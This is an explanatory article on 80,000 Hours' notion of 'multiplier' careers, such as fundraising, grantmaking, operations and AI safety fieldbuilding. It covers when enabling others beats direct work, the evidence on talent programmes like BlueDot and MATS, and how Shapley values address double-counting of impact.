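# Multiplier careers: the 80,000 Hours case for roles that increase other people's impact

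## What 80,000 Hours means by a multiplier

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good through their work. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It developed within the effective altruism movement, whose members, as MacAskill describes them, use evidence and scientific reasoning to work out how to help others as effectively as possible. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that it had finished separating from Effective Ventures, the charity group that had housed it. That year, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* also announced that its staff would put their new effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual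 work) go safely.

Much of 80,000 Hours' advice is based on the idea that a person can often do more good by helping other people do good than by tackling a problem alone. The organisation calls someone who does this a multiplier. Multiplier work is usually contrasted with direct work, which is work on the problem itself, such as running experiments or drafting policy. Direct work can be done at a government body or a company as well as at a charity (EA Forum, 2021). 80,000 Hours has no official category of "multiplier careers", and its staff do not always use the word "multiplier" in quite the same sense.

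### The definition and where it came from

80,000 Hours explains the idea most plainly in Part 3 of its career guide, a series of articles written mainly for students and recent graduates. The current version, *3 evidence-based ways anyone can have a real impact*, covers what people can do without changing jobs, which is to give 10% of their income to effective charities, vote and campaign, or become a multiplier. The multiplier passage is for readers who lack money or influence but may know somebody who has it. 80,000 Hours tells them that by "mobilising and enabling others, it's often possible to do more" than they could alone.

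In the example, someone who does an hour of a famous scientist's admin, lab preparation or childcare frees an hour for research, and needs no scientific talent to do it. If, to use invented numbers, an hour of the scientist's research does 20 times as much good as the best thing the helper could have done with that hour, then an hour of childcare does as much good as 20 hours of the helper's best alternative. The multiple could be lower if the scientist spends the free hour on something else or if the helper needs instructions. If explaining the task takes 45 minutes, the scientist gains only 15 minutes and the multiple falls from 20 to five. Earlier in the same article, 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about charity volunteers, whose work can easily be worth less than the managers' time it takes up.

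The idea predates the term "multiplier". In *80,000 Hours*, the 2017 book version of the guide, Todd called it "supporting others in having an impact" and did not mention multipliers in that passage. He gave the example of Kyle, who became a scientist's assistant because he thought the scientist's work could change the world. Another of Todd's acquaintances set up a scheme at work for giving 1% of pay to charity, and raised far more than one person could have donated.

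In 2019, 80,000 Hours set the guide aside for a more serious series of articles. It brought the guide back in 2023, partly, it said, because survey data suggested that people who had changed careers were more likely to have used the older, chattier text. By then "multiplier" was in a heading of Part 3. The 2023 version of *No matter your job* tied the word to "mobilising others", but one of its own examples was about freeing up time for someone who hardly needed mobilising. Ben co-founded SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, with the researcher Kevin Esvelt, and ran its strategy and operations so that Esvelt could do more research.

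Todd then revised the guide for an edition that Penguin Random House published in May 2026. The current Part 3 uses the phrase "mobilising and enabling" and replaces the SecureBio example with the one about the scientist's hour. The new wording broadens the category to include assistants, managers and everyone else who makes already committed people more productive.

### From favours to whole careers

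Part 3 is about favours and spare-time projects. In Part 6, *Which careers help the most people?*, 80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to choosing a career, though without giving multipliers a heading. It sorts careers into five approaches: earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), communicating ideas, research, government and policy, and building organisations. Communicators mobilise people, and organisation builders help large groups coordinate. In the research section, 80,000 Hours also praises the administrators and managers who keep research groups running.

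80,000 Hours has changed its categories over the years. In 2017 Todd listed four: earning to give, advocacy, research and direct work. He put grantmakers under advocacy and operations staff under direct work. *Which jobs help people the most?*, the 2023 version of Part 6, no longer listed direct work, and 80,000 Hours staff warned that the categories were not meant to be comprehensive. The five approaches therefore can't be sorted into multipliers and non-multipliers.

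Elsewhere the organisation uses the word more narrowly. *In which career can you make the biggest contribution?*, an 80,000 Hours article, defines leverage as roughly the value of the resources a person can put towards a solution. It lists being a multiplier under "Mobilise others", one of several routes to leverage. Spreading ideas, assisting an impactful person, building organisations, research and donating each have a separate heading. The staff would like perhaps 10–20% of their readers to become multipliers, and they give their own jobs as a full-time example. That percentage makes sense only under the narrow definition, since most of the careers 80,000 Hours recommends would count as multiplying under a broad one.

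80,000 Hours also uses the term in the broad sense. Its *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, a review of careers in running offices, budgets and hiring, opens with the statement that operations staff "act as multipliers". Singh (2018) made the same case to an effective altruism conference in *Force multiplication*. The current definition fits this broader use, and the role descriptions below follow it.

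### How the multiplying works

Advocacy can be a multiplier because writing an article takes the same effort whether ten people read it or ten thousand. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaigner spends 200 hours on an article, 20,000 people read it, and one reader in a thousand responds with 50 hours of useful work. The campaigner's 200 hours then lead to 1,000 hours of work by others. 80,000 Hours adds that careful advocacy is neglected, because there is little money in spreading unpopular but important ideas.

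80,000 Hours' favourite example is Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet health official who lobbied the World Health Organization to start its smallpox eradication programme. Smallpox killed 300–500 million people in the twentieth century. Donald Henderson usually gets the credit for ending it because he ran the programme, but he joined after it had started, and 80,000 Hours argues that it would probably have succeeded under someone else. Without Zhdanov, 80,000 Hours argues, eradication would have come much later or perhaps never. The case shows how large an advocate's effect can be but gives little evidence of how often advocates achieve anything like it. 80,000 Hours says that some advocates reach millions while others struggle to persuade a single person.

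A grantmaker decides, or advises on, who gets a donor's money. Grantmakers need to know a field well enough to tell promising proposals from useless or harmful ones, and they sometimes think up a project and find someone to run it. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking* calculates that someone who makes $10 million a year of grants 10% more effective does as much good as a donor who gives about $1 million. Programme officers at large foundations may oversee between $5 million and $40 million a year.

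80,000 Hours calls a 10% improvement "often achievable" but gives no measurement of it. The improvement also has to be measured against what whoever would otherwise have had the job would have achieved. If the runner-up would have managed 8% (an invented figure), the person hired adds 2%, or $200,000. Runners-up may well be good, since Coefficient Giving, a large funder in effective altruism, had hundreds of applicants in one hiring round for research analysts and made five offers. The review discloses that Coefficient Giving has given grants to 80,000 Hours.

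The same reasoning covers civil servants. 80,000 Hours puts US federal spending at $142 million a year for each of about 12,000 senior officials and political appointees, and at $425 million for each of the 4,000 political appointees alone. Both figures are the same total, about $1.7 trillion, divided by different numbers of people. These averages don't show how much of the budget any one official could redirect.

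**Management and operations.** Operations staff set up payment systems, recruit and train people, run events and free their colleagues from distractions. If a manager makes an organisation of 100 people 3% more efficient, the gain equals three extra staff. In a team of ten, the same 3% equals less than a third of a person, which is less than the one post the manager fills.

80,000 Hours reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, spend more than 95% of their working time on research because the operations team handles the rest. If ten researchers had previously spent 80% of their time on research, the increase to 95% would add the work of 1.5 full-time researchers. One operations manager who achieved this would add more research than an eleventh researcher, who would add 0.8 at the original 80%. If it took two operations staff, hiring two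 researchers instead would add slightly more, at 1.6.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the guide's example of such a career. He took a PhD in comparative genomics, then went into research management at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which studied threats to human survival. He later led efforts to set up a similar group in Cambridge, and for a time managed both. 80,000 Hours thinks the field would have moved much more slowly without him. This is an insider's judgement, and he was one of the 12 people 80,000 Hours consulted for the operations review.

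The numbers in that review are also rough, and it describes all those given here as "highly approximate". In a 2017 survey, leaders of effective altruism organisations put the median value of a recent junior hire at $250,000 in donations over three years, and of a senior hire at $1 million. Those figures covered all kinds of staff together. 80,000 Hours also asked two people who hire and manage operations staff. One of them, Kyle Scott, said $300,000 for a good junior hire and $5 million for a senior one.

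**Community building** adds to the work on a problem by bringing in people who would not otherwise have worked on it. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, a student at Stanford, found no group on campus discussing risks to human survival and started the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, whose courses and conferences eventually involved hundreds of people. The benefit depends on what participants do afterwards, not on how many attend. Suppose an organiser works for a year and five participants then each spend three years on the problem. If none of them would have done so otherwise, the organiser has added 15 years of work. If four would have done so anyway, the organiser has added three. If the organiser's year brings in less than one extra year of work from others, 80,000 Hours counts the effort as having no net positive return. Fieldbuilding, which means recruiting, training and supporting people in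 one field such as AI safety, works in the same way.

### Hard cases

80,000 Hours defines earning to give as taking a job whose direct effect is neutral or slightly good, but which pays more than the person would otherwise have earned, and donating a large part of the extra. Its example is Jeff, a software engineer at Google. In 2012 figures, someone in his position could earn $250,000 and give away half, nearly enough to pay two nonprofit chief executives $65,000 each. By the wording of Part 3, Jeff is a multiplier, because he enables two other people to work. Yet both Part 3 and the article on leverage treat donating and multiplying as separate. Fundraising counts as multiplying, so persuading a colleague to donate is multiplying but donating the same amount yourself is not, although the charity receives the same money.

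This distinction makes some sense. A donor supplies money and needs the skills to earn it, while a fundraiser, a recruiter or a manager has to change what other people do. But the distinction is a convention, and it is easiest to treat earning to give as a closely related category with its own name. In any case, 80,000 Hours no longer puts earning to give first. EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* dates the shift towards research, advocacy and policy to around 2015.

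80,000 Hours concedes in a note that research can count either as a solution or as a way of getting leverage on one, and that the choice "doesn't really matter". It matters a little for classifying careers. If Alan Turing is a multiplier because his abstract mathematics enabled a great many people to do useful things, then so is every researcher whose results anybody uses, and hardly any direct work is left to compare multipliers with. It is better to classify researchers by what they spend the day on. Someone working on the problem is doing direct work, however many people later use the findings. Someone who maintains a shared dataset so that other groups can run their experiments is much closer to operations.

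"Multiplier" describes how someone spends their working time more accurately than it describes a profession. A professor who spends three days a week on experiments and two supervising students does both direct and multiplier work, and no rule can classify the whole job as one or the other. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about a schoolteacher, who can help pupils directly, develop new teaching methods, tell pupils about pressing problems, and tutor privately in order to donate more. The mix can also change over a career. Jeff spent ten years earning to give, then did direct work at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, now SecureBio, writing code and analysing data to detect new pandemics. He later managed the whole project there.

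The term excludes the hours a doctor spends treating patients or a policy analyst spends drafting a bill, because the good comes from the person's own work on the problem. It also excludes help that adds no good, such as when an assistant saves an hour for someone whose work achieves nothing, or a manager introduces systems that take up as much of the staff's time as they save.

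## When enabling others does more good than direct work

80,000 Hours' first example of a multiplier is someone who comes across a high-impact job that may not suit them and tells a friend, who takes it. According to 80,000 Hours, this does as much good as taking the job yourself, and more if the friend is better at it. A footnote adds that the amount of good "also depends on the impact they would have had otherwise".

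Taking the footnote into account can reverse the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new job does 10 units of good a year whichever of the two takes it, the friend's present job does 4 and the reader's does 1. If the reader takes the new job, they do 14 units of good in total. If the friend takes it, they do 11, so passing the job on is worse even though the friend is just as good at it. If the friend's present job did no good, passing the new job on would be better, by 11 units to 10. When the two are equally good at the new job, the claim in the main text is exactly right only if their present jobs are equally valuable.

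In Part 6 of the guide, 80,000 Hours compares earning to give with persuading two other people to do it, and says persuading them does "probably about twice as much" good. If each person would donate $50,000 a year, the two recruits give $100,000. If each recruit was already giving $10,000, the persuader has added $80,000. If each also has only a 50% chance of agreeing, the expected gain is $40,000, less than the $50,000 the persuader could have donated. 80,000 Hours uses the comparison to show the power of communicating ideas, and doesn't suggest persuading everyone to earn to give. Someone can also do both, for example by donating and talking to colleagues over lunch.

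In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026), who works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds fieldbuilding, compares spending a little time on direct work with spending it on getting an equally talented friend into direct work for life. Successfully recruiting the friend almost doubles the recruiter's lifetime impact. If both have 40-year careers and the recruiter spends one year persuading, they do 79 years of direct work between them, instead of the 40 the recruiter would have done alone. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected total is still 43 years, and the recruiter breaks even at one in 40.

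The odds look so good because a short effort can lead to a long career. If the friend would do only five years of useful work, perhaps because AI then takes over, the break-even chance rises to one in five. One commenter on Bergal's post, who expects AI to surpass top experts by 2028, thought that perhaps half of next year's entrants would never catch up with AI systems at research. Someone replied that recruits often start useful work in under a year.

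### The condition

Bergal calls this the naive case and says it depends on how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been and how easily the recruiter can persuade similarly talented people. The guide's footnote adds what the recruits would have done otherwise. Together these give a condition for when multiplying beats direct work:

Σᵢ Δpᵢ × (vᵢ − uᵢ) > D

Here Δpᵢ is the change in person i's chance of doing the work, vᵢ is the value of that work, uᵢ is the value of what the person would otherwise have done, and D is the value of the direct work the multiplier gives up. The sum includes everyone the multiplier affects, including people they put off. Suppose an organiser raises the chances of 20 students by five percentage points each, and each student's new work would be worth 10 units, compared with 4 for the alternative. The organiser adds 20 × 0.05 × (10 − 4) = 6 units, which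 is worthwhile if the organiser's own research would have produced less than 6.

The condition leaves out people who would have entered the field anyway but start sooner or do better work because of the help. Their extra months of work or output belong on the left-hand side too.

### Whether people can be influenced

Bergal's main evidence that career choices can be influenced, and aren't too chaotic for anyone to change much, is a survey that the Coefficient Giving team ran in 2023. The 329 respondents were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed relatively likely to do so, and they included staff at AI companies and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career path. 60% of the lists included a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups appeared in 25%, 80,000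 Hours in 20% and the EA Global conferences in 12%.

Bergal warns that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting. Knowing that Coefficient Giving was asking may also have primed people to mention its grantees. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, so they are poor evidence about what works now. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career review, gives the result as "over 60%" of several hundred people in the field, which slightly overstates both figures.

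Even a perfect sample would not have measured Δp, because the survey covered people who had entered the field or were close to it. It missed those who attended the same university groups and went into other careers, such as accounting. Respondents also can't observe what they would have done without the group. Bergal's testimonials show how much an "important influence" can vary, even among people who could all truthfully put a programme in their top four. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he runs, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker, thinks she took AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner because people around her in Oxford were already thinking about it. Julian Hazell, another grantmaker, would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but more slowly.

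A comparison group would help show whether a talent programme changed its participants' careers, but *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes and found that none had published one. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. In a MATS alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen may well have found another way into the field.

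Thomas-Walters proposes following applicants who scored just above and just below a programme's cutoff, and checking how many work full-time on AI safety 18 months later. The two groups should be similar in ability, so the difference in the share doing this work would estimate Δp for borderline applicants. Most cohorts are too small for this (LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people), so several programmes would have to pool their data. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied that its main goal is to get talented people into the field faster, even if many would have got there anyway. Thomas-Walters answered that the same comparison could measure the time to a first job. The evidence so far strongly suggests that programmes influence some people, but it doesn't show how many.

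### Able recruits and displaced candidates

In Bergal's example, the friend is as talented as the recruiter, but the average person on a course may not be. If each recruit does half as much good as the recruiter would have done, breaking even takes twice as many recruits. But 80,000 Hours points out that the best people in a field are considerably more productive than their peers, so one outstanding recruit can make up for many ordinary ones.

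Outstanding people may also need the least help. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for AI safety training commented on Thomas-Walters' audit that the top three of 15 participants often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Replying to a different commenter, Thomas-Walters argued that the most impressive applicants are also among the most likely to have entered the field without a programme.

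Multiplying a programme's average effect by the average value of its participants can overstate its impact a good deal. Suppose one of ten participants would do 50 units of good in the field and the others 5 each, ignoring the good they would do otherwise. If the programme raises everyone's chance of entering the field by 10 percentage points, it adds 9.5 units. If it raises the most valuable participant's chance by one point and everyone else's by 11, the average increase is still 10 points, but the gain falls to about 5.5 units.

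A recruit may also take a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled. Thomas-Walters asks whether the recruit would have got the job without the programme, and whether the employer could have hired someone just as successful. Programmes publish some evidence on the first question, mostly self-reports, but none on the second.

Displacement probably varies a lot by role. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that 2,000–2,500 fellows should still graduate in 2026. One more aspiring junior researcher may just add to the surplus of applicants. MATS Research, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, also described hiring so selective that it keeps promising candidates out.

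80,000 Hours replies that a job with hundreds of applicants can still be hard to fill, because few of them have what the employer wants and those few get several offers. The best candidate is often much better than the runner-up. IAPS, an AI policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of a fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied to help run it. Someone who finds a good operations manager for IAPS has probably displaced fewer people than someone who finds another fellow. In either case, the runner-up may do something useful elsewhere, so displacement isn't a total loss.

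The impact of direct work also has to be discounted for what would have happened without it. In Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026), Keyur Doolabh, an Australian emergency doctor, estimates that he saw patients perhaps 20 minutes sooner than another doctor would have. Applying this discount only to recruiters would bias the comparison towards direct work.

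### What recruits leave behind

The value of a recruit's previous work depends heavily on who is judging. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street before choosing a year of AI safety internships. Most people who worry about AI would say little was lost, unless Nanda had planned to donate much of the salary.

Other cases are harder. A commenter on Bergal's post objected that people with a decade's experience of feeding the homeless, or a background in public health, seem to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills. Someone replied that the field also needs recruiters, operations staff and communicators, and mentioned two public health doctors who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Their example shows that such people can be useful in AI safety, but not that they are more useful there than they were before.

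If a doctor who does 6 units of good in public health switches to AI work, someone who values that work at 10 units sees a gain of 4, while someone who values it at 3 sees a loss of 3. No survey of career influences can settle this, because the disagreement is about which problem matters more and whether the work helps.

### How multiplying can backfire

Fundraising is one way to multiply impact, but Part 3 of the guide opens with fundraisers who did harm. Between 1991 and 1995, about 1,500 people made charity parachute jumps at two British centres. They raised more than £120,000, of which £45,000 reached charities, and their injuries cost the National Health Service around £610,000. 80,000 Hours suspects that the study behind these figures missed some donations, but says that even five times as much money would not have covered the medical bills.

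Recruiters can do less visible harm by steering people away from better options, or by bringing in people who do bad work and alienate allies. 80,000 Hours adds that the most capable newcomers may be the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives. In the condition, a person who is put off has a negative Δp. If an organiser gains five recruits worth 4 units each but drives away one person worth 30, the field is worse off by 10 units.

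80,000 Hours thinks bad outcomes are much rarer than good ones. It argues that most fieldbuilding only prompts people to think about their options, that people notice advice that doesn't suit them, and that few give up on AI safety after one bad impression. It also admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey. Someone who left after a tedious first meeting would not have been among the survey's 329 respondents, so the survey likely undercounts such harms.

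The larger risk is that the work itself does harm. Some critics think the AI safety field has sped up AI progress by drawing attention to its economic potential, or made political agreement harder by associating safety with liberal politics. If they are right, recruiting more people into the field adds to the harm. 80,000 Hours answers that such critics can still recruit for the work they think is good. Bergal's personal best guess is that groups focused on catastrophic risk have done more good than harm overall, even counting the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor imprisoned for fraud.

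### The BlueDot Impact estimate

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses on AI safety. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. It assumes that the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join the field, and concludes that BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. BlueDot has a team of seven, so that is about 14 careers per staff member.

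The 10% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. The simplest reading is that one in ten of the 1,000 people would not be in the field without BlueDot. The table varies that share and then allows for recruits who took jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled.

| Share who would not otherwise have joined | Careers added if nobody is displaced | If half only displace others | If nine in ten only displace others |
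|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 20 |

Only the worst case, with two careers added, falls below one career per staff member. The staff also haven't spent whole careers at BlueDot. Seven people working since 2021 would have put in about 35 years, while ten recruits who each stayed for ten years would put in 100. But these figures give no value to the recruits' previous work and treat the recruits as being as able as the staff. They also leave out the volunteers and paid facilitators who teach the courses, and the good that BlueDot's funding could have done elsewhere. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in a note that the true figure is more complicated, partly because some alumni will leave the field and others will join later, but still considers 100 a reasonable approximation.

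BlueDot's records suggest that 10% is not absurd. Of the 342 people it accepted onto its 2022 alignment course, 18 already worked on AI safety, and by 2024, 123 did. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had wanted such a career when they applied. BlueDot's staff believed that most of the other 20 would not have entered the field without the course. Those 20 are 16% of the 123, but the staff were judging their own course and had no comparison group.

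The figure of nearly 1,000 is also odd because, according to the same 80,000 Hours review, "over a thousand" people worked full-time on AI risk in 2025, which would make almost everyone in the field a BlueDot graduate. But the two numbers don't measure the same thing. The field total draws on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. A commenter on McAleese's post thought this was probably a significant underestimate, with dozens of organisations missing. The BlueDot figure is more recent and may count jobs at places that McAleese didn't include.

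By October 2026 BlueDot Impact was publicising an interview with its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, that put the number of people working full-time on making AI go well at two to three thousand. By that count, BlueDot's 1,000 alumni would still be a third to a half of the field. Such a high share shows that many people take the courses on their way into the field. It may also mean that the courses have become a normal step for people who would have entered it anyway, which would make the 10% too generous. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take it "because they're already interested in the topic". Many of them will also have used other programmes, which may claim credit for the same careers.

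BlueDot Impact's *About us* now lists a team of 20, more than 10,000 people trained and $71 million raised. An average of five careers per team member, from dividing the earlier figure of 100 by the current team, would undercount the work of staff whose students have not yet had time to find jobs.

### Recruiters who recruit recruiters

Hurford (2015), in *EA risks falling into a meta trap*, worried that each extra step between a person's work and its eventual impact, such as recruiting a recruiter instead of a researcher, might add more risk than leverage. Hurford described one such plan and admitted funding a version of it. A donor pays someone to find mentors, who advise new student groups, which recruit students, who later earn money and donate it to effective charities. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan has a 33% chance. At 50% a step, it has a 3% chance.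 Hurford accepted that the plan could still be worth funding, because success might bring in dozens of donors.

Overestimates also multiply in long chains. If three organisations in a chain each overestimate their effect by 50%, the estimate at the top is more than three times the true figure.

As a student, Hurford used to joke about a "Club Club", whose members would meet only to discuss how to recruit more members. Suppose one recruiter brings in three people, each of them brings in three more, and so on for four rounds, until the last round has 81 people. That would be very valuable if they all became researchers, but if they too became recruiters, nobody would have done any research yet. A later critic of meta work thought few real chains would go this far, since most eventually lead to some direct work. The critic worried more that they would produce much less direct work than their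 founders expected.

Hurford recommended more scrutiny for every step between a plan and its results, and split donations equally between meta projects and direct charities. Direct work can also recruit people. GiveWell, which researches where donations do the most good, spent little on outreach in its early years and gained much of its publicity from people who found its research and liked it. Todd replied in *Why we need more meta* that readers were wrong to conclude from Hurford's post that the movement was already doing too much meta work. He added that most people in meta charities already knew these arguments.

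AI safety does not look much like Club Club at present. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two fieldbuilding organisations, that about 2,000 research fellows and only 300 non-research fellows will train in 2026. Both organisations want more fieldbuilders, so they have some interest in highlighting this gap. But Żurek's review lists senior mentors among the people the field lacks, so a researcher who could supervise five research fellows may do more good by staying in research than by leaving to recruit a sixth.

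## Who gets the credit: the double-counting objection

BlueDot, MATS, 80,000 Hours and a student group may all count the same person's career among their results. In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey Savoie (2018) objected that such claims can make every organisation in a group look worthwhile even when the group as a whole is wasting money. Savoie worked at Charity Science, which raised money for effective charities and helped start new ones.

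In Savoie's example, a person discovers effective altruism through Charity Science and then reads the blogs of Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save, which both ask people to pledge part of their income. The person signs both pledges and donates $1,000 through GiveWell. Suppose each of the four organisations spent $500 to persuade this donor. Each can report that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Charities would have received twice as much if the four organisations had donated the $2,000 directly.

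Double-counting can also happen with new projects. Fortify Health would not exist without its founders, and both founders thought it would not exist without Charity Science's support either. Its early donors also have a claim to credit. Savoie knew of no complete solution, but asked organisations to publish their calculations, agree on common methods and let outsiders check the results.

Savoie compared the problem to one at the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate teams estimated the deaths from each disease. In one poorer country, the estimates for the four deadliest diseases added up to more than 100% of all deaths. The comparison is imperfect because each death is counted under one cause, while a donation can depend entirely on several organisations at once.

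### Why true claims can add up to too much

John Halstead made this point in a reply three days later. Suppose Giving What We Can influences only Darren, who gives $1 million to effective charities over his life and would have given nothing if he had never heard of the organization. Charities would have $1 million less without Darren and $1 million less without Giving What We Can, so each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. But if both were absent, charities would still have only $1 million less.

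Halstead argued that both figures are right but that adding them is a mistake. Darren's figure compares the real world with one where Giving What We Can still exists, and Giving What We Can's figure compares it with one where Darren still exists. The sum isn't the difference between the real world and any other world.

All four organisations in Savoie's example could be telling the truth. If three of them will spend their $500 regardless of what the fourth does, the fourth can turn $500 into $1,000. But the four claims can't be added together to say that the organisations raised $4,000. Another commenter suggested that Savoie's main concern was getting organisations to plan together, and Halstead agreed with that part of the argument.

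### What survives of the objection

Accurate estimates of each person's impact can still lead people to a bad decision. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, uses a case from Rohin Shah in which Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If Alice expects Bob to give to P, she can complete P and get 15 units, or fund Q and get 10, so she gives to P. Bob reasons the same way. Together they do 15 units of good, when funding Q and R would have done 20.

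Sempere concludes that people shouldn't try to maximise their counterfactual impact, but doing so could also have led Alice and Bob to the better result. If Alice expects Bob to give to R, she gives to Q, because her $1,000 alone would leave P half-funded and useless. In the first version, they get the worse result because each expects the other to choose P, which they could avoid by talking to each other first.

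*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, an essay defending the counterfactual view, considers a similar objection. Four people can save 100 lives on a joint rescue mission, or 50 lives each on their own. The essay argues that such cases stop looking like counterexamples once people work out the counterfactuals carefully. If one rescuer could persuade the other three to split up, doing so would have a large counterfactual impact, because it would raise the total from 100 lives to 200. If the others are going regardless and need a fourth person, joining them is right, because it saves 100 lives instead of 50.

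Funders face the same difficulty. A commenter on Savoie's post imagined that GiveWell spends $6 on research, The Life You Can Save spends $6 on publicising it, and charities receive $10 as a result. Neither organisation would raise anything without the other. If the research is going ahead anyway, paying $6 for the publicity is worthwhile. If GiveWell will do the research only because it expects the publicity, a donor who pays for the publicity is helping to spend $12 to raise $10, and should fund neither. A donor who could fund both should compare the $10 with the full $12.

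The commenter doubted that two organisations often depend on each other this much, since either could do something else with its $6. If each could raise $5 alone, each would have a counterfactual impact of $5, and the two figures would add up to $10. Because each figure is less than $6, they would also show that neither organisation was worth its cost.

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* largely accepts the rest of the objection. It says that when two parties' actions are "coupled", people should evaluate the parties as a single agent. It also warns against "single-player" thinking, which treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. Suppose a research institute is short of $100,000. A donor who fills the gap may achieve less than it seems, because other donors would probably have filled it eventually. But the donation still has value, because it frees those donors to fund something else and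 lets the institute's leaders spend less time fundraising.

### How the Shapley value divides a result

Some of Savoie's readers proposed dividing the credit so that the shares can't add up to more than the total impact. The usual method is the Shapley value, a rule from the mathematical theory of cooperation. Each party's share is the amount it adds when it joins the project, averaged over every possible order in which the parties could join.

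If a recruit and a recruiter are both needed to produce 100 units of good, whoever joins second adds all 100. Each joins second in half of the possible orders, so each gets credit for 50. Now suppose there are two recruiters, A and B, and either could have brought the recruit in.

| Order of joining | Recruit adds | Recruiter A adds | Recruiter B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
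| Recruit, B, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, recruit, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, recruit, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, recruit | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, recruit | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **66.7** | **16.7** | **16.7** |

Each recruiter's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other would have done the job. But without any recruiter, the 100 units would be lost. The Shapley value gives the two recruiters a third of the credit between them.

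In general, party i's share is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parties, S is any group that leaves out party i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is what the group would achieve. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. Covarrubias, in an EA Forum entry also called *Shapley values*, describes this more loosely as the average of a party's counterfactual impact over the different ways the parties could have come together.

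The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, parties that contribute equally get equal shares, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and a party's share of two separate projects is the sum of its shares in each.

In Savoie's example, the four organisations and the donor are all necessary, so each gets credit for $200 of the $1,000. An organisation that spent $500 for a $200 share no longer looks cost-effective.

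Sempere also applies the rule to hiring. An organisation creates a job worth 100 units, and seven equally good applicants would otherwise do nothing useful. The eight parties can join in any order, and the organisation adds 100 units unless it joins first. It should therefore get seven-eighths of the credit, or 87.5 units, and each applicant should get 1.79. Sempere gives 85.71 and 2.38, which are the correct figures for six applicants. The error doesn't change the conclusion that most of the credit goes to whoever created the job.

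The rule also works when organisations change each other's spending. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bednets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as good. Effective altruists call this leveraging. The opposite is funging, where one funder's money displaces another's. Suppose that without AMF's $1 million, the British aid department DFID would have spent $500,000 on the nets, which it now spends on something half as good. The table gives Sempere's results in dollars' worth of bednets.

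| Case | Party | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging (total $1.4 million) | AMF | $1.2 million | $1.1 million |
| | Gates Foundation | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Funging (total $1.25 million) | AMF | $750,000 | $875,000 |
| | DFID | $250,000 | $375,000 |

The counterfactual figures add up to too much in the first case ($1.6 million) and too little in the second ($1 million). Organisations that could easily replace each other may therefore together claim less than they achieved, which is the opposite of double counting.

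### Deciding, funding and praising

Sempere argued that if everyone maximised their Shapley value per dollar, the total good done would be as large as possible. But the rule can fail when other people have already made their decisions. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that if Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P, Alice can produce 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q. Her Shapley share of P is only 7.5, so if she simply follows the rule, she chooses Q and does less good. Ord suggested applying the rule only to people whose decisions are still open, and treating everyone else's decisions as part of the background. Alice is then the only party, so she completes P.

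Halstead had raised a similar problem. Suppose a project will produce $1 billion of benefits if one more person spends $2, and that person's share of the credit is a billionth, or $1. Someone who went by the share would refuse to pay, and the $1 billion would be lost. Refusing would be sensible if a billion people each had to spend $2 and none had done so yet, because the project would cost $2 billion. But once all the others have paid, the only cost left to weigh against the benefits is the last $2.

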